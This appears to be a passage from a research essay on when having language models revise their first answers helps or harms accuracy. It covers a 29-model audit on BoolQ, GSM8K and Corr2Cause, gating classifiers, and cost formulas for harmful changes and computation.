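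The harm rate can move in either direction even when models get feedback. *LongCLI-Bench* (2026) gave coding agents the results of their previous attempt before each new one. Between the second and third attempts, Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate on the tests for code that already worked fell from 95% to 90%, while GPT-5.3-Codex's rose from 95% to 100%. All this makes one extra pass a safer default than several, unless a developer has also measured the later rounds.

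### An audit of 29 models

Zhang's September 2026 study is the broadest test of when revision helps. It covers 29 models with up to 123 billion parameters. Not every model has results on every task, so the study includes 82 combinations of model and task. For each combination, Zhang compared keeping every first answer, revising every answer, and using a gate to decide which answers to revise.

| | BoolQ | GSM8K | Corr2Cause |
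|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 3,270 | 1,319 | 2,246 |
| Models | 28 | 28 | 26 |
| Models whose accuracy fell with unconditional revision | 20 | 10 | 9 |
| Gates that beat both keeping and revising everything | 19 of 25 | 5 of 28 | 5 of 25 |

Unconditional revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations, almost half. This happened most often on BoolQ, where nearly all the models got more than 80% right at first and had little to gain.

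Zhang also varied the review prompt for 11 of the models on BoolQ, using the same first answers each time:

- Neutral: check that the answer is consistent, and change it only if the passage clearly contradicts it.
- Stay: prefer the first answer unless something directly contradicts it.
- Hard stay: a stronger version of the same instruction.
- Switch: move away from the first answer if the earlier reasoning has a plausible weakness.
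- Hard switch: a stronger version of that.

All five prompts lowered average accuracy, and the neutral prompt lowered it least. Pushing the models harder to switch added more right-to-wrong changes than wrong-to-right ones. The two "stay" prompts did worse than the neutral one, which is odd because a model that kept every answer would lose no accuracy.

The results on the other two tasks need more caution. Many first scores on GSM8K are implausibly low. Qwen2.5-7B got 21.7% right in Zhang's study but 91.9% in Yang and colleagues'. Zhang allowed at least one model only 256 tokens per answer on this task, so some first answers may have been cut off. Llama-3.1-8B's 25-point gain may therefore come largely from a poor first prompt or a tight token limit, problems that a better set-up would have avoided without a second pass.

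Three models scored exactly 84.77% on their first answers to Corr2Cause, most likely because they always answered "no" and 84.77% of the correct answers are "no". Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a programming model, rose from 56.1% to 83.7% after review, close to the same score. The review prompt included an instruction to correct an answer that the premise didn't justify, which may have pushed this model towards "no" without improving its reasoning about causes.

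### How gates decide

A gate selects which answers to revise and is meant to keep the repairs while avoiding the harm. Zhang's gates used information from the first pass, such as the log-probability of the answer, the model's relative preference for yes or no, the length of the response, and whether a program could read the answer. They didn't use internal signals like those researchers found in Gemma. Zhang trained statistical classifiers on questions with known answers to predict which revisions would help or harm. Because the gate runs before the second pass, it also avoids the computation for the revisions it rejects.

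Suppose the gate sends a share *d* of the wrong answers and a share *f* of the right ones to be revised. If the recovery and harm rates among those answers are the same as before, accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*)*dr* − *afh*.

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) splits the effect of correction in the same way for a system that looks up reference values. For Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a gate that sent 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones for a second pass would turn a loss of 1.1 points into a gain of about 1.3. Zhang's gate for this model did slightly better, raising accuracy from 89.3% to 90.7%. A perfect gate would have allowed all 122 repairs and none of the 159 harmful changes, raising accuracy to about 93%.

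The next table shows the best case for gating and the worst, along with two others.

| Accuracy (%) | Keep all | Revise all | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6 | 77.8 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |

With the gate, Qwen2.5-7B gained five points instead of losing more than eight, but Qwen3-Coder lost its entire 27.6-point gain. For Llama, the gate beat the first answers by 26 points, but revising everything achieved nearly all of that. This is why a gate needs to be compared with both keeping every first answer and revising every one.

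A gate that finds doubtful answers can still fail, because revision may not fix them. Reitich gives an example from GSM8K in which one model wrote two solutions to each problem and another model chose between them. First answers were least accurate on the longest problems, those with six or more sentences, where 54% were right. Only in this group did the extra step lower accuracy, because it fixed only about 4% of the wrong answers and made about 7.5% of the right ones wrong. On the shortest problems, 78% of first answers were right, and the extra step still added 2.6 points. Reitich chose sentence count after trying six such features on the same problems, so the pattern may not hold for other problems.

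On BoolQ, simple gates did almost as well as the more complicated full gates. A cutoff on a single measure of confidence or log-probability gained a median of 0.4 points over the first answers, compared with 0.5 for the full gates, though Zhang tested the two kinds on different sets of models. Both medians were far below Qwen2.5-7B's gain.

### Limits of the gate results

Zhang rightly calls the gate results exploratory. Some of the original records are missing, and Zhang could recheck the answers question by question for only two of the 82 combinations. For the rest, the available summaries don't confirm that the gate and the two simple policies were tested on the same questions. Three gates that supposedly revised every answer scored differently from the policy of revising every answer, which should be impossible.

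Zhang also couldn't confirm that every gate was tested on questions it hadn't trained on. Earlier versions of the training program chose cutoffs using the validation questions they were given. If the reported scores come from those same questions, they overstate how well the gates would do on new ones.

In another selection step, a program picked one of the three policies for each model and task in advance, instead of taking whichever scored best afterwards. It picked the gate 50 times, the policy of revising every answer 22 times, and the policy of keeping every answer 10 times. In 10 of the 82 combinations, the chosen policy still scored below the first answers.

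Separate runs of the same model can also give very different results. In the main results, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 35.5% to 36.1% after revision. In another summary, it fell from about 35.5% to 8.3%, and Zhang couldn't establish how the two runs were related.

Well-documented rates may not carry over to new questions. Reitich measured both rates on a mixture of easy and hard arithmetic and used them to predict accuracy on a different mixture. The predictions were off by 7.1 points on average. Using separate rates for each level of difficulty cut the error to 3.8 points. Developers should measure the rates on questions like the ones their system will answer.

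### When harm costs more than a repair gains

So far, we have given equal weight to spoiling a correct answer and fixing a wrong one. That works for exam scores, but often not elsewhere. If other programs depend on a piece of code, breaking it may do more harm than fixing a faulty piece would do good.

Zhang gives a formula that allows for this. Let λ be the cost of one right-to-wrong change, measured in repairs, and let *c* be the cost of one second pass, also measured in repairs. The average benefit of revising an answer is then

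(1 − *a*)*r* − λ*ah* − *c*,

and revision pays only when

*a* < (*r* − *c*) / (*r* + λ*h*).

Zhang's experiments cover only the case where λ is 1 and there is no penalty for computation, but we can apply the formula to the published counts. Without that penalty, revision is worthwhile as long as λ is less than the number of repairs divided by the number of harmful changes. This threshold is 381/44, or 8.7, for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and 7.9 for the third-graders. The Llama model had a far higher harm rate than the pupils, but its threshold is slightly higher because it made so many repairs.

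GPT-5.6 Terra made 17 repairs and 15 harmful changes on the design problems, so its gain disappears if a harmful change outweighs more than about 1.1 repairs. Llama-3.1-70B made only 0.77 repairs per harmful change on BoolQ. Revising all its answers would make sense only if a spoiled answer mattered less than a repaired one, for instance because a later check would catch most of the spoiled ones.

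### When computation has a price

The computation used by a second pass matters most when the gain is small. On BoolQ, Olmo-3.1-32B made 96 repairs and 40 harmful changes in 3,270 second passes, a net gain of one right answer for every 58 passes. Its first answers were 85.8% right, well below its break-even point of 93.6%. If we counted the computation for each pass as a loss equal to 2% of the value of a repair, the break-even point would fall to 84.5%, and revising every answer would no longer be worthwhile. Llama-3.1-8B gained one right answer for every four passes on GSM8K, so revising would still be worthwhile with a much larger deduction for computation. Even then, majority voting might gain more from the same computation.

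Gates look better when computation is taken into account. Qwen2.5-72B scored 89.08% on BoolQ when it revised every answer and 88.99% with a gate, a difference of about three questions. But the gate avoided 96% of the text that the model would have generated while revising. Zhang's estimate leaves out the computation needed to run the gate and read the longer prompt. It also leaves out the labeled questions needed to train the gate, which someone may have to write and check by hand for each new task.
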